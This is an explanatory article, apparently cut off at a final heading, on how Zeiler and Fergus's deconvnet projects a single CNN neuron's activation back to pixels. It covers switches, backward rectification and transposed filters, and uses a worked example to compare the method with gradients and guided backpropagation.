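# Deconvolutional networks for inspecting single neurons in convolutional networks

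## What the method is for and where it came from

A deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, is a tool for looking inside a convolutional network, the type of neural network that came to dominate image recognition after 2012. The deconvnet starts from the activation of a single neuron in a trained network, sets every other activation in that layer to zero, and runs the network's operations backwards until it reaches pixels. The resulting image, called the projection, is meant to show what pattern in the input caused the activation. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, then at New York University, introduced this use in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).

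Zeiler and Fergus had a practical reason for wanting to know how convolutional networks work. In 2012 a convolutional network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its error rate was 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Nobody could explain in much detail how it did this, and Zeiler and Fergus complained that designing better networks therefore came down to trial and error.

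### What a convolutional network computes

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products. Then it shifts the filter by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeats the calculation. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter, so the grid of sums, called the feature map, records how well each part of the image matches the filter. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the example of a 3 × 3 filter that moves over a 4 × 4 input with a stride of 1. The filter fits in four places, so the feature map is 2 × 2.

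The layer then applies the rectifier (ReLU), max(x, 0), which sets negative values to zero. Many layers follow this with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of the map. Pooling shrinks the map and makes it less sensitive to exactly where a pattern lies, but the pooled map no longer contains the position of the maximum within each region.

Each later convolutional layer repeats these steps on the feature maps of the layer before it. The final layers are fully connected, which means that every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below. A last function, the softmax, turns the final values into a probability for each category. The network learns its weights by training on labelled images. Backpropagation computes how the error changes with each weight, and each weight is then adjusted slightly to reduce the error. Hadji and Wildes (2018),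 in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, trace the design to Fukushima's Neocognitron and LeCun's 1998 handwriting recogniser. They attribute its revival in 2012 to the large ImageNet dataset and the computing power to train on it.

The main network that Zeiler and Fergus inspected took images of 224 × 224 pixels and had five convolutional layers:

| Layer | Size of one filter | Feature maps | Neurons in one map | Receptive field (pixels) |
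|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 7 × 3 | 96 | 110 × 110 | 7 × 7 |
| 2 | 5 × 5 × 96 | 256 | 26 × 26 | 27 × 27 |
| 3 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 75 × 75 |
| 4 | 3 × 3 × 384 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 107 × 107 |
| 5 | 3 × 3 × 384 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 139 × 139 |

The receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect a neuron, and the last column follows from the filter sizes and strides. A first-layer neuron depends on 7 × 7 pixels. Neighbouring neurons' patches start two pixels apart, so pooling over a 3 × 3 block of neurons widens the field to 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels. Pooled values lie four pixels apart, and a second-layer filter spans five of them in each direction, so its field is 11 + 4 × 4 = 27 pixels wide. By the fifth layer, a neuron can depend on more than a third of the image's area.

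### A neuron is not a feature map

A neuron is one unit of a layer, and in a convolutional layer it is one position in one feature map. The fifth layer in the table has 256 feature maps of 169 positions each, so it has 43,264 neurons but only 256 filters, because all the neurons in a map apply the same weights to different parts of the image.

Writers often blur the distinction between a neuron and a filter. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, a survey of visualisation methods (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018), uses "neuron" for the filter itself. The distinction matters here because the deconvnet isolates one activation, at one position, for one input image, whereas the best-known pictures are labelled by feature map. Zeiler and Fergus took a feature map's nine strongest activations across 50,000 validation images, projected each one separately and printed the nine results as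 a block. This grouping is sensible because the neurons in a feature map share weights. However, each picture still belongs to one neuron and one photograph, so a statement about the whole feature map generalises from nine extreme cases.

### Why deeper neurons are hard to picture

First-layer filters need no special tool. Each has 7 × 7 × 3 weights, so it can be printed as a small colour image that shows an edge at some angle or a patch of colour. A second-layer filter has 96 slices of 5 × 5 weights, and each slice acts on a different feature map. A bright square in a printed slice would mean only that the neuron's activation rises when that feature map is active at that position. Relating this to pixels requires going back through the first layer's rectifier and pooling, and the path through the pooling step differs from image to image.

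Researchers in 2013 had a few ways to investigate what a unit responds to. The simplest was to run many images through the network and look at the patches that excited the unit most strongly. This requires no theory and is unlikely to mislead anyone badly, but if a patch contains a dog on a lawn, we can't tell whether the neuron responds to the dog or the lawn. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues proposed adjusting the pixels of an image to maximise the unit's activation. Zeiler and Fergus objected that this needs careful initialisation and gives no information about the unit's invariances, meaning how far the pattern can change before the unit stops responding. Other researchers had tried to provide that information by using second derivatives to compute how the activation falls off around the optimal image. Zeiler and Fergus thought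 this quadratic approximation was too crude to capture the more complicated invariances of higher layers.

The method keeps the real images and adds a picture of what in each patch drives the neuron's activation. It uses deconvolutional networks, which their inventors had built for a different purpose.

### From learning features to probing them

Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks*, proposed the first version in 2010 as a way of learning features without labels. The appeal of doing without labels was plain enough at the time: Zeiler and Fergus (2010), in *Learning Image Decompositions with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, complained that convolutional networks needed an inconveniently large amount of labelled data. The 2010 model turns the usual direction round. It treats each colour channel $y_c$ of an image as a sum of feature maps $z_k$, each convolved with a filter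 $f_{k,c}$, and looks for the maps and filters that minimise

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_c \Big\| \sum_k z_k * f_{k,c} - y_c \Big\|^2 + \sum_k |z_k|.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. Many different sets of feature maps could reconstruct the same image, so the second term favours sparse ones, with most entries at zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Training alternates between improving the maps and improving the filters, keeping one fixed while the other changes. The maps of one layer then serve as the input image for the next. A three-layer model trained on photographs of fruit and city streets learned oriented edges in its first layer and corners, T-junctions and curves in its second.

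This model had no pooling, and each layer reconstructed only the layer directly beneath it. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, changed both things. They added max pooling together with "switches", a record of where each maximum had been, and with the switches they could put pooled values back in place on the way down. Every layer could now reconstruct the image itself. For the fourth layer, the reconstruction is

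$$\hat{y} = F_1 U_1 F_2 U_2 F_3 U_3 F_4 z_4,$$

where each F convolves with a layer's filters and each U unpools according to that layer's switches. Once the switches are fixed, the whole chain is linear, so any single entry of $z_4$ makes its own separate contribution to the image. The 2011 paper exploited this. It took the few largest fourth-layer activations for an image and projected each one down to pixels alone. For a photograph of a woman, one projection contained her left eye, mouth and left shoulder and little else, while another contained mostly hair. That is the later inspection method in all but name, applied to a model that had learned by reconstructing images.

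The unsupervised approach did not work well for object recognition. Zeiler's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), reports that neither classification performance nor speed necessarily scaled well, and that a brief attempt to add labels suggested extreme sparsity was not useful for classification. After the 2012 ImageNet result, he and Fergus moved to ordinary supervised networks and kept the deconvnet as a tool for inspecting them.

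In its new role, the deconvnet is not trained. It applies the trained convolutional network's filters in the reverse direction and takes its switches from an ordinary forward pass. In 2011, the filters and feature maps were optimized to reconstruct the image, so there was reason to expect the downward path to produce something faithful to it. A classifier's filters are instead trained to produce correct labels. Nothing in that training encourages the reverse path to produce a meaningful picture, so whether it does must be tested empirically.

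Early results were encouraging. Zeiler and Fergus applied the deconvnet to Krizhevsky's architecture and found aliasing artefacts in the second-layer pictures, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4. The first-layer filters, which can be viewed without a deconvnet, covered very high and very low frequencies but little in between. Reducing the stride to 2 and the filter width from 11 pixels to 7 gave cleaner pictures. It also lowered the top-five error, the share of validation images whose true category was not among the network's five highest-ranked answers, from 18.1% for their own copy of Krizhevsky's network to 16.5%.

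### The several meanings of "deconvolution"

In mathematics and signal processing, deconvolution undoes a convolution, as when software recovers a sharp photograph from a blurred one. The name suited the 2010 model, in which finding the feature maps for given filters is a problem of this kind, and its inventors borrowed methods from image deblurring to solve it. The name suits the probe less well because the probe performs a transposed convolution. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this operation as broadcasting, in which each input value multiplies the whole filter and the layer adds up the overlapping copies.

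A small example shows that a transposed convolution does not invert a convolution. Sliding the filter (1, 2) along the input (3, 1, 4) gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 and 1 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. The transposed convolution of (5, 9) adds five times the filter at the first position to nine times the filter at the second, which gives (5, 19, 18) instead of the original input. No method could recover the input from the outputs alone, since (5, 0, 4.5) also gives (5, 9). Dumoulin and Visin explain this with matrices. If a convolution multiplies the input by a matrix C, the transposed convolution multiplies by Cᵀ, which restores the shape of the input but not, in general, its values. They advise against the word "deconvolution" for this reason. Zeiler and Fergus wrote in 2013 that the transposed filters invert the filtering step, but used the more careful "approximately invert" in their 2014 conference version.

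"Deconvolution" can also mean a transposed convolution whose weights are trained for a task, as in many later networks. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) lists semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image) and super-resolution among its uses, alongside visualisation. Some researchers also train a decoder to reconstruct images from a network's feature maps and call that a deconvolutional network, as in *S3Pool* (2016). Such a decoder can fill in plausible detail learned from its training images, which the untrained probe cannot do. The two are easy to mix up. For example, *Laplacian pyramids for deep feature inversion* (2015) wrongly describes Zeiler and Fergus as having learned their deconvnet.

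### The neuron, the image or both

If we keep only the second output in the small example, (5, 9) becomes (0, 9), and the transposed convolution gives (0, 9, 18), which is the filter (1, 2) multiplied by nine. A first-layer neuron's projection is therefore always its filter, and the image affects only the brightness.

Deeper in the network this stops being true, because the signal passes through pooling steps on its way back and the switches send it to wherever the maxima lay in that particular photograph. In the 2011 paper, activations in the same fourth-layer feature map therefore give quite different pictures for different images. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a January 2013 paper also by Zeiler and Fergus, contains a more worrying example. They projected all the third-layer feature maps of a trained convolutional network together for a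 photograph of a horse. When the pooling steps chose positions with probabilities that followed the activations, the projection showed the horse's structure. When the steps chose positions uniformly at random, almost all of that structure was lost. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the switches, since random choices in the forward pass also alter the activations, but it suggests that much of what looks like the network's knowledge of horses comes from the recorded positions.

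Zeiler and Fergus wrote that a projection resembles a small piece of the original image because the switches are peculiar to that image. They held that the structures in the projection nevertheless appear in proportion to their contribution to the activation. If they are right, the projection describes both the image and the neuron. But a projection determined almost entirely by the image would also resemble a small piece of it and look just as convincing, so the resemblance alone does not show whether a given projection describes the neuron, the image, or both.

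## Reversing the network layer by layer

To work out how much of a projection comes from the neuron and how much from the image, we need to know where each of them enters the calculation. The procedure of Zeiler and Fergus starts from a trained network, one image and one neuron:

1. Run the image forwards through the network and save the switches, the positions of the maxima in the pooling regions.
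2. Choose a neuron with a positive activation and set every other activation in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position that its switch recorded, with zeros elsewhere.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter: apply the layer's transposed filters, which produces a signal for the layer below.
6. Repeat the unpooling, rectifying and filtering for each layer on the way down, until the signal reaches the pixels.

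If a layer has no pooling, the procedure skips unpooling and starts with the rectifier. Zeiler and Fergus's main network pools only after layers 1, 2 and 5. Suppose we pick a neuron in one of the 13 × 13 feature maps of layer 5, before the pooling. The deconvnet rectifies its activation and applies the transposed filters three times, passing through layers 4 and 3 to reach the pooled maps of layer 2. It then unpools the signal from 13 × 13 to 26 × 26, rectifies it and filters it to the size of layer 1's pooled maps, 55 × 55. Another round of unpooling, rectifying and filtering produces a 224 × 224 pixel colour image. The image is zero outside the neuron's receptive field, so only that region is worth printing.

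In symbols, the forward pass through layer $l$ is

$$a_l = W_l\,p_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad h_l = \max(a_l, 0), \qquad p_l = P_l\,h_l.$$

Here $p_{l-1}$ is the output of the layer below (for the first layer, the image itself), $W_l$ is the matrix that carries out the layer's convolution, and $b_l$ holds the biases, learned constants that the layer adds to each filter's sums. $P_l$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that picks the maximum out of each pooling region, so it contains the switches. The backward pass is

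$$\hat h_l = \max(P_l^\top\,\hat p_l,\; 0), \qquad \hat p_{l-1} = W_l^\top\,\hat h_l.$$

The hat notation follows Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks*, which gives a formula for each reversed layer. A hat marks the backward signal, which has the same shape as the forward values but contains different numbers. For a given neuron and starting value, the image affects the backward pass only through the matrices $P_l$, and the weights determine the rest.

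### Isolating one activation

In a typical layer, thousands of neurons can be active at once, and the backward pass would add all their signals together. Setting every activation but one to zero ensures that everything in the final picture traces back to a single neuron. This has to include the other positions in the neuron's own feature map as well as the other maps. Leal-Taixé and Niessner's lecture slides, *Visualization and Interpretability*, describe a looser version that picks a strongly activated filter in the third layer and zeroes out all the other filters. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, that would leave up to 169 activations in place. The resulting picture may be useful, but it would overlay the patterns from every position where the filter matched instead of isolating one neuron.

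Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge that the method shows a single activation and leaves out the joint activity of the layer. Adding up the pictures of separate neurons doesn't recover that joint activity. It would have worked in the 2011 model of Zeiler and colleagues, where the path down to the pixels was linear for fixed switches, but the rectifier in the 2013 version makes the path nonlinear. If one neuron sends −4 to a unit and another sends it 1, the rectifier sets the total of −3 to zero, but the 1 gets through if we project the two neurons separately.

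Doubling the starting activation still doubles every pixel of the projection, as in a linear map, because the backward pass adds no constants and max(x, 0) doubles when x doubles. The strength of the activation therefore affects only the overall brightness, which most authors rescale before printing. This is why Mahendran and Vedaldi can start from a 1 at the chosen neuron instead of its actual activation. A rescaled projection can't show whether the neuron was strongly or barely active.

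### Unpooling with the switches

Many different feature maps pool to the same result, so no procedure can recover the original from the pooled map alone. The switches make an approximate inverse possible. Zeiler and colleagues expressed it with matrices. Each row of $P_l$ contains a single 1, which marks the position to read a value from, and the transposed matrix writes a value back to that position. If a pooling region contained (3, 1), the switch records the first position, and a returning signal of 4 becomes (4, 0).

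In the 2011 model, the pooling regions also extended across neighbouring feature maps, and the switch marked the value with the largest magnitude. An ordinary classifier has simpler switches because it pools within one map and after the rectifier. Even so, the first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 switches, each with nine possible settings, while the image has only 150,528 colour values.

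Zeiler and Fergus use the switches to preserve the structure of the stimulus. If a diagonal edge crosses several pooling regions, the maxima lie along the diagonal, and the switches return the values to those positions. Using a fixed position in each region would place the values on a regular grid instead.

Pooling discards every value that was not a maximum, so when unpooling expands a 55 × 55 map back to 110 × 110, at least three quarters of the positions are zero. This makes the projection a badly incomplete reconstruction of the feature map, but it still leaves out very little of why the neuron was active, because the discarded values had no effect on the layers above for this image.

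Two awkward cases arise in practice. Zeiler and Fergus's pooling regions are three units wide but only two units apart, so neighbouring regions overlap, and one large value can be the maximum of several regions at once. Several pooled values then return to the same position. The formula that Mahendran and Vedaldi give adds them:

$$\hat h_v = \sum_{u\,:\,s(u)=v} \hat p_u,$$

where $s(u)$ is the position that the switch of region $u$ recorded. Multiplying by $P_l^\top$ does the same thing. Code that copies values into an empty grid, and overwrites whatever is already there, will keep only one of them and give a different picture.

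The other awkward case is a region with no unique maximum. Exact ties between positive values should be rare, but the forward rectifier produces many zeros, and a region where nothing matched the filter contains only zeros. Which of these zeros the software selects as the maximum doesn't affect the network's output, but it can change the projection, as the worked example below shows.

### Rectifying on the way back

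Zeiler and Fergus include the backward rectifier because the forward rectifier makes every feature map non-negative, and they argue that a valid reconstruction of a feature map should be non-negative too. In their 2021 survey, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification Tasks*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari say instead that the backward rectifier is there to let only positive influences on the output travel back.

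These justifications treat the returning signal as two different things. If it is a reconstruction, the number that arrives at a unit is an estimate of the unit's activation, and −4 is an impossible estimate because rectified activations can't be negative. But −4 makes sense if the signal measures influence, because it means that activity in this unit would lower the chosen neuron's activation. In that case, the rectifier deletes real information. For example, a neuron that fires for a vertical edge unless there is texture beside it would give much the same picture as one that fires for any vertical edge.

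How much of the effect of inhibitory (negative) weights disappears depends on the depth. In the layer directly below the chosen neuron, every unit receives a signal from that neuron alone, so all the negative weights vanish unless overlapping pooling regions mix them with positive ones. Further down, each unit sums signals from many units above it, and negative terms can cancel some of the positive ones before the rectifier acts on the total. No rectifier follows the last set of filters, because pixels can have negative values after Zeiler and Fergus subtract the average image from each photograph before feeding it to the network. Negative weights in the first-layer filters therefore appear in the projection as dark pixels.

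The rectifier step also distinguishes the deconvnet from backpropagation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the unpooling and filtering steps are the same in both methods. With backpropagation's rule at the rectifiers, the deconvnet would compute the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to each pixel.

### Applying the transposed filters

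The filtering step is the transposed convolution described earlier, which adds a scaled copy of the filter to each patch that the filter covered. Zeiler and Fergus describe the same operation less intuitively, as applying each filter flipped vertically and horizontally.

Ayyar and colleagues work through the reason for a 3 × 3 input $y$ and a 2 × 2 filter $f$. The filter fits in four places, which gives four outputs $o_{11}$, $o_{12}$, $o_{21}$ and $o_{22}$. The central input $y_{22}$ lies under the filter every time, but under a different weight. At the top left position it meets the bottom right weight $f_{22}$, and at the bottom right position it meets the top left weight $f_{11}$. The signal that returns to it is therefore

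$$\hat y_{22} = \hat o_{11} f_{22} + \hat o_{12} f_{21} + \hat o_{21} f_{12} + \hat o_{22} f_{11}.$$

If we read the outputs in their normal order, we read the weights in reverse, so sliding the flipped filter over the grid of returning signals gives the same sum. The corner input $y_{11}$ contributes only to $o_{11}$. To get the right sum for it, we surround the grid with zeros before sliding the filter, which also restores the 2 × 2 signal to 3 × 3.

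When there are many feature maps, the reverse step swaps inputs and outputs as well as flipping the filters, just as transposing $W_l$ swaps its rows and columns. Each of the 256 second-layer filters in Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 slices, one per first-layer map. To compute the signal for the tenth first-layer map, the reverse step uses the tenth slice of every filter and sums the 256 results. Where the forward filter moved two pixels at a time, the copies that the reverse step adds up are two pixels apart.

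A wrongly flipped filter is easy to miss because it still produces something that looks like a picture. A simple numerical check is that $(Wx)\cdot y$ and $x\cdot(W^\top y)$ must be equal for any input $x$ and any signal $y$. In the example from the previous section, the filter (1, 2) turned (3, 1, 4) into (5, 9), and its transpose turned (5, 9) into (5, 19, 18). Taking (5, 9) as the signal, the two products are 5 × 5 + 9 × 9 = 106 and 3 × 5 + 1 × 19 + 4 × 18 = 106. If the filter were the wrong way round, the second product would be 89.

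The transpose doesn't invert the convolution, so using it needs another justification. Zeiler and Fergus appeal to precedent. Autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input) and restricted Boltzmann machines often use the same weights in both directions. But those models learn their weights by reconstructing their input, which a classifier doesn't. Leal-Taixé and Niessner give a better reason in their slides. Each input contributed to the output through a particular weight, and the transposed filter returns the signal through the same weights, so inputs with large weights receive a large share of it. This reason doesn't depend on inversion, but it describes less than a reconstruction, because the returning signal reflects how heavily the neuron weights an input, regardless of that input's value.

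The backward pass does not use biases because it applies only the transposed weight matrix, as Mahendran and Vedaldi's formulas show. A bias sets how good a match a neuron needs before it becomes active. Suppose two neurons have identical weights, but one has a high bias and is active on almost any image, while the other has a low bias and is active only for a near-perfect match. If both are active for the same photograph, their projections differ only in brightness.

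### Contrast normalisation and fully connected layers

After pooling in layers 1 and 2, Zeiler and Fergus's network normalises contrast across the feature maps, scaling down an activation when other maps are strongly active at the same place. The deconvnet does not undo this normalisation on the way back, so the signal passes through unchanged.

Using the identity to reverse the normalisation is an approximation, because in the forward pass each normalised activation depends on several feature maps. The approximation seems harmless. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared it with the exact derivative of the normalisation in AlexNet, the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, and found that the choice had only a minor effect, with the identity giving slightly sharper deconvnet pictures.

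Zeiler and Fergus projected only from convolutional layers, but the procedure extends to the fully connected layers above them. A fully connected layer also multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a bias, $y = Ax + b$, so its reversal is $\hat x = A^\top \hat y$. To project from one of the 4,096 units in layer 6 of their network, we multiply by the transposed matrix and arrange the resulting 9,216 numbers as 256 maps of 6 × 6, the size of layer 5's pooled maps. The deconvnet then continues with the usual unpooling.

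The same method works for the unit that represents a category, as long as we start from its value before the softmax. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, rules for matrix multiplication, rectifiers and max pooling are also enough to reverse several later architectures, including VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet.

### A worked example

A row of five pixels, (1, 2, 0, 3, 4), is enough to show all the steps. The first layer has two filters, A = (1, −1) and B = (−1, 1), which slide along one pixel at a time without flipping. Filter A gives a positive sum where brightness falls from one pixel to the next, and filter B where it rises. There are no biases. The layer rectifies the sums and then keeps the larger value in each pair.

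| Forward pass | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter sums | −1, 2, −3, −1 | 1, −2, 3, 1 |
| After the rectifier | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 3, 1 |
| After pooling in pairs | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Switches | position 2; tie between 3 and 4 | positions 1 and 3 |

A second-layer neuron has weights (1, 1) on the pooled map A and (−1, 1) on the pooled map B. Its activation is 2 + 0 − 1 + 3 = 4.

For the backward pass, we multiply each of the neuron's weights by 4 to get the signal for the pooled maps. The second region of map A contains only zeros, so we need a rule for setting its switch. Suppose the software picks the region's first position, which is position 3 of the map.

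| Backward pass | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal for the pooled maps | 4, 4 | −4, 4 |
| After unpooling | 0, 4, 4, 0 | −4, 0, 4, 0 |
| After the rectifier | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 0 |

Three non-zero values remain, and each one adds a copy of its filter to the image, multiplied by 4:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A at position 2:}&\quad (0,\; 4,\; -4,\; 0,\; 0)\\
\text{A at position 3:}&\quad (0,\; 0,\; 4,\; -4,\; 0)\\
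\text{B at position 3:}&\quad (0,\; 0,\; -4,\; 4,\; 0)\\
\text{Projection:}&\quad (0,\; 4,\; -4,\; 0,\; 0)
\end{aligned}
$$

The rectifier has removed the −4 that came from the neuron's inhibitory weight on map B. If the −4 had been kept, it would have added (4, −4) to the first two pixels and changed the projection to (4, 0, −4, 0, 0). The weight does affect the neuron's activation. Raising the first pixel from 1 to 2 removes the rise between the first two pixels, which lowers the first pooled value of map B from 1 to 0 and increases the activation from 4 to 5. But the projection is zero at the first pixel, so a reader would conclude that this pixel did not affect the activation.

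Now let the software take the second position in the tied region. The signal of 4 goes to position 4 of map A, where it adds (0, 0, 0, 4, −4), and the projection becomes

$$(0,\; 4,\; -8,\; 8,\; -4).$$

The image, the weights and the activation are the same as before, and only the convention has changed. The convention need not be a deliberate choice. Rectifying and then pooling gives the same output as pooling and then rectifying, so a programmer may use either order. If pooling comes first, the region contains −3 and −1 instead of two zeros, so there is no tie. The switch records the second position, and the projection is (0, 4, −8, 8, −4). If rectification comes first and ties go to the first position, the projection is (0, 4, −4, 0, 0), even though the network's output is the same.

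Neither projection explains this activation well. The four pooled values contributed 2, 0, −1 and 3 to it, so most of it came from the rise between the third and fourth pixels. That rise is missing from the projection (0, 4, −4, 0, 0) because the tied region sends back a fall between the same two pixels, which cancels it exactly. Yet the tied region contributed nothing to the activation. The other projection contains the rise, but it also has a fall from the fourth pixel to the fifth, although the image gets brighter there.

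Both faults occur because the deconvnet takes positions from the forward pass but not strengths. It therefore sends a signal of 4 through every weight of 1, whether the unit at the other end had an activation of 3 or 0. This conflicts with Zeiler and Fergus's statement that structures in the projection appear in proportion to their contribution. In a large network, these misplaced signals may partly average out over hundreds of feature maps, but a five-pixel example is too small to show how much. A gradient would avoid this particular problem because it sends nothing back through inactive units.

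### From numbers to a picture

The projection contains positive and negative numbers with no natural scale, so we have to choose how to turn them into colours. A common choice is to show zero as mid-grey, positive values as brighter and negative values as darker. The projection (0, 4, −4, 0, 0) then becomes a white pixel and a black pixel on a grey background. If we plotted absolute values, those two pixels would look the same and the direction of the edge would be lost.

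Mahendran and Vedaldi rescale each picture separately. They find the value that only 0.5% of its pixels fall below, divide the picture by a fixed multiple of that value, and apply a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that compresses extreme values. Zeiler and Fergus note that they enhanced the colour contrast in their figure showing how features develop during training.

This rescaling makes faint pictures legible, but it means that brightness can't be compared between pictures. It can also hide a weak signal. Mahendran and Vedaldi took a picture of a neuron in VGG-16, made with a variant of the deconvnet, and compressed its range of intensities, which raises weak values relative to strong ones. This revealed a signal at the sides, which had looked empty, and the neuron's receptive field was much larger than it had appeared in the original print. An area that looks empty in a printed projection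 may therefore just have small values.

### A piece of the image, not a sample

As Zeiler and Fergus said, the switches make a projection resemble a small piece of the input image. For a fifth-layer neuron in their network, the deconvnet uses no switches until the signal reaches the pooled maps of layer 2. Before that, it applies only fixed filters and backward rectifiers, so the signal is the same for every photograph apart from its brightness.

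The switches of layers 2 and 1 then distribute the signal over the places where the lower filters responded most strongly to this photograph. At each of those places, the last step adds a copy of a first-layer filter, typically a short edge or a patch of colour. Because the copies lie where the filters matched the photograph, the result looks like a faint sketch of it, limited to the neuron's receptive field.

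Without pooling there are no switches, and the procedure can run without an image. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a network without pooling and obtained clear patterns for its first three layers, but no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher ones. They concluded that a deconvnet with switches is conditioned on an image and does not directly visualise what the network has learned. Experiments are needed to determine how much of a given picture comes from the switches.

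Zeiler and Fergus warned that the projections "are not samples from the model". A generative model represents a probability distribution over images, and sampling from it produces new images that can show what the model has learned about images in general. A deconvnet has no such distribution and makes no random choices, so the same neuron and photograph always give the same projection. The published figures show blocks of nine similar pictures, such as dog faces for one fourth-layer feature map. Each face comes from a separate photograph that contained one, although together they look like variations generated by the network.

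Zeiler and Fergus also concluded that, because they had trained the network to tell categories apart, its projections implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative, or useful for that task. The procedure alone doesn't support this conclusion, because it works downwards from one activation and doesn't use the layers between that neuron and the category scores. A neuron can therefore produce a clear picture even if its activation has no effect on the final classification.

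## Choosing the rule at the rectifiers

Simonyan and colleagues established that the deconvnet differs from backpropagation only at the rectifiers by writing each operation's derivative next to its deconvnet counterpart. Let $X_n$ be the input to the $n$-th operation, $f$ the activation of the chosen neuron and $R_n$ the deconvnet's signal at the same point. For a convolution with filter $K_n$, the two backward steps are

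$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}} \star \hat K_n, \qquad R_n = R_{n+1} \star \hat K_n,$$

where $\hat K_n$ is the flipped filter. For max pooling, where output $p$ is the largest value in the region $\Omega(p)$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n(s)} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}(p)}\;\mathbf 1\big[s = \arg\max_{q\in\Omega(p)} X_n(q)\big].$$

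The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The position of the maximum is the switch, so this is unpooling under another name. (Where regions overlap, both methods add up the signals that return to the same position.) The two methods part at the rectifier:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}}\,\mathbf 1[X_n > 0], \qquad R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf 1[R_{n+1} > 0].$$

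Backpropagation uses the rectifier's input from the forward pass to determine whether the signal passes back down, whereas the deconvnet uses only the sign of the signal itself.

Simonyan and colleagues called this difference slight and concluded that gradient methods generalise the deconvnet, because a gradient can start from any layer, not only a convolutional one. That conclusion is too strong, because the deconvnet also extends to fully connected layers and neither rectifier rule is a special case of the other. The difference may not be slight either, since a network applies a rectifier after almost every layer.

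Springenberg and colleagues added a third rule, guided backpropagation, which imposes both conditions. If $a$ is the forward input to a rectifier and $r$ is the signal that comes back to it, the rules are:

| Rule | Signal sent on | What it needs from the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $r$ where $a > 0$ | switches and rectifier masks |
| Deconvnet | $r$ where $r > 0$ | switches |
| Guided backpropagation | $r$ where $a > 0$ and $r > 0$ | switches and rectifier masks |

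A rectifier mask is the record of which units had a positive input.

### The five-pixel example under each rule

The earlier example used the image (1, 2, 0, 3, 4) and a neuron with an activation of 4. We now start the backward pass from 1 instead of 4, so that the gradient is a true derivative. The tied pooling region again returns its signal to its first position.

| | Map A | Map B | Result at the pixels |
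|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input to the rectifier | −1, 2, −3, −1 | 1, −2, 3, 1 | |
| Signal coming back | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | |
| Kept by the gradient | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | (1, 0, −2, 1, 0) |
| Kept by the deconvnet | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Kept by guided backpropagation | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1, −2, 1, 0) |

All three rules keep the signals at position 2 of map A and position 3 of map B. Those two signals alone give the guided result, (0, 1, −2, 1, 0).

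The gradient also keeps the −1 at position 1 of map B, because the unit there was active. The negative sign means that this unit lowers the neuron's activation. Multiplying filter B by the −1 adds (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), which puts a 1 at the first pixel and cancels the 1 at the second.

The deconvnet drops that −1 but keeps the 1 at position 3 of map A, where the rectifier's input was −3 and its output was 0. The returning signal is positive there because the neuron has a positive weight on that pooling region. Keeping this 1 adds (0, 0, 1, −1, 0), the false fall in brightness that hid the image's steepest rise in the earlier projection.

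Only the gradient correctly predicts how the activation changes when we change a pixel. If we raise the third pixel by 0.1, the activation falls from 4 to 3.8, which matches the gradient of −2 there. If we raise the second pixel by 0.1, both the rise before it and the fall after it become steeper. The steeper fall adds 0.1 to the activation and the steeper rise subtracts 0.1, so the activation stays at 4. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both put a 1 at this pixel, so neither result is a derivative of the activation.

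Multiplying each result by the pixel values and summing shows which contributions each rule includes. The gradient gives 1 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 0 = 4, which equals the activation because the example has no biases. Guided backpropagation gives 5 because it includes the excitatory contributions, 2 and 3, but not the inhibitory −1. The deconvnet gives 2 because it adds the silent unit's −3 to the same 2 and 3, even though the rectifier had kept that −3 from reaching the neuron.

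The tie between the two zeros in map A no longer affects the gradient or guided backpropagation, since both block the signal at either position. Only the deconvnet's result depends on the convention for breaking the tie.

### What question each rule can answer

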